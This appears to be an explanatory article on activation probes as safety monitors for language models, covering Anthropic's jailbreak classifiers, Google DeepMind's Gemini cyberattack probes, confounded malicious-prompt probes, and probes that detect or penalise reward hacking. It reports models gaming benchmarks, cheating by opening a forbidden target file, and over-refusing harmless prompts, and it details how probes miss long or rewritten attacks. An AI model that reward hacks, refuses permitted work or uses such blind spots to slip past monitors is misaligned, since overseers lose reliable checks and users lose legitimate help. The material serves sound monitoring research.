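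Anthropic uses a probe as a first filter against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then built a full system to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Constitutional Classifiers++*).

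A linear probe on the model's activations scores every token as the model writes, and the system smooths these scores with a moving average. If the result exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Anthropic tested the system on real traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Without the second stage, the probe would have blocked all the exchanges it escalated at the same threshold. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for its earlier system.

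The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. It may partly detect scientific subject matter, but this confound does little harm here because the second stage can clear requests that the probe wrongly flags. The second stage can't catch attacks that the probe misses, because it only checks what the probe flags.

The traffic figures don't measure how many attacks the system missed. To find those, Anthropic paid people to try to break it. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an earlier system. This is encouraging but thin evidence. At the earlier system's rate, they would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none.

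### A short attack in a long prompt

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind also wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), they trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of them only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts that were mostly computer code and averaged over 900,000 tokens. The table gives error rates in per cent for four of these probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier. For the "rewritten attacks", another Gemini model hid each request in a story.

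| Detector | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 47.56 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 14.15 |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 43.39 |
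| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 42.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 20.65 |

The first probe caught 86% of the short attacks and less than 1% of the long ones. This can happen without a confound. Suppose a probe gives each token of a harmful request a score of 5 and every other token −1, and flags a prompt if the average is above zero. If the request takes up 200 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt, the average is 0.2 and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request gives an average of about −0.999. The probe scores every token correctly but misses the attack, so reading the right property is not enough for a good alarm.

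Taking the highest score instead of the average fixes this but causes false alarms on long prompts, which have more tokens that could trigger one. If each harmless token independently had a one in 10 million chance of triggering the alarm, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger it 0.01% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens about 9% of the time. The probe in the second row shows the same trade-off. The team selected the probe in the fourth row for further work. It uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens and does reasonably well on both kinds of long prompt. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

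The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Sending the 8% of cases with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either one alone, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini. However, their error rates come from test sets, and the probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks. They acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

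### Bombs and bread

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that a confound can ruin an alarm. They trained linear probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using at most 500 prompts from each source. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same sources. The table shows the results on other collections, in per cent, for the largest model of each family. These probes were trained on malicious prompts from ForbiddenQuestions and harmless instructions from Alpaca.

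| Model | Accuracy, same sources | Harmless prompts flagged (Dolly) | Malicious prompts flagged (HarmBench) | Malicious prompts flagged (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.4 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.4 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 99.4 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

The probes on Gemma and Llama flagged harmless prompts more often than malicious ones, probably because the malicious training prompts were questions and the harmless ones were mostly instructions, so a probe could separate them by their form. Many prompts in AdvBench are malicious instructions, which such a probe would classify as harmless. Probes trained with a different malicious set flagged 10% to 43% of the new malicious prompts, which is still far too few.

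To find out what the probes were responding to, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts but otherwise keep the wording, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the originals still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased these versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly, so the phrasing had triggered most of the alarms. When asked, the models themselves recognised at least 96% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, so they could make the distinction that the probes missed.

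Wang and colleagues also found that a classifier based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes on the original sources. Words were therefore enough to classify those examples, but the probes may not have relied on them. The study gives good reason for caution about probes trained on one malicious and one harmless collection, but it doesn't show that probes must fail. McKenzie's team removed giveaway words from their training data, and Google's training data included harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

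The uneven transfer of deception probes seems to have a similar cause. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-playing scenarios, and it had an AUROC of 0.61 on another dataset. A probe trained on that second dataset reached 0.87 using just 100 directions taken from the role-playing activations.

What a probe reads matters in practice because it helps people predict what the probe will miss. Someone who knows that a probe responds to questions can predict that it will miss malicious instructions, but they couldn't predict this from its 99% accuracy on held-out prompts alone.

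### Reward hacking

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has built probes for reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open models did this in 50% to 96% of their attempts at three agent benchmarks. Examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution despite instructions to solve the problem.

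Goodfire built probes from the difference between mean activations on simple synthetic code examples. It reports that the probes generalise well beyond these examples and catch cases that language models miss when they read the agent's chain of thought. False alarms are also much less of a problem when reward hacking is common. If half of all attempts involve it, 99% of the alarms from a probe with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate are correct.

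The title makes the stronger claim that models "know" what they are doing. To support this, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activate the direction most strongly. One describes computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another describes an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. Such examples make it less likely that the direction only picks up a quirk of the code. But they are the texts with the highest activations, and an alarm also has to classify the many texts near its threshold.

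### From alarm to reward

Goodfire has also used probe scores in training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, from February 2026, describes using them as rewards to reduce hallucinations. In November 2026, Fel, Kowal and colleagues, in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used them to discourage cheating. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on a number puzzle and told it not to open a file that contained the target number. For each group of 32 attempts, they changed the reward to

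r′ = r − λs

where s is how many standard deviations the attempt's highest probe score lies above the group's average, and λ is at most 0.4. An attempt that opens the file might earn a reward of 1 with s = 2, which leaves 0.2. An honest attempt that succeeds on the third try earns 0.87, and with s = −0.5 this rises to 1.07. Training then favours the honest attempt, although the original reward favoured the other.

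Within ten updates under the ordinary reward, the model was opening the file in every attempt. With the penalty, it rarely opened the file and solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without it. A penalty based on a random direction had no such effect. On chess puzzles, which were not part of the training, the model trained on the ordinary reward opened a forbidden solution file 99% of the time, while the penalised models did so at most 0.4% of the time.

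"Honest" has a narrow meaning here. The puzzle also gave a range for the target number, and the target was always the lowest number in it. A model could learn this pattern without opening the file, and the penalty was not meant to prevent that.

In another experiment, the whole reward came from a harmfulness score. A version of Mistral 7B fell from 0.70 to 0.01 on a measure of harmful answers, but it also answered fewer safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process (80%, down from 98%). Wang's team found that their probes flagged 40% to 80% of such prompts. A reward based on a probe may teach a model to avoid whatever the probe confuses with harm, although other kinds of safety training can also make a model refuse too much.

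The largest model in the paper has 32 billion parameters. In TIME's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Harry Booth writes that the models are roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems, and that nobody yet knows whether the method works on the complex tasks used to train those systems. He also discloses that TIME's owner runs Salesforce, which has invested in Goodfire. Using one probe as both a reward and an alarm adds a further risk, because the probe may stop being informative about a model trained against it.
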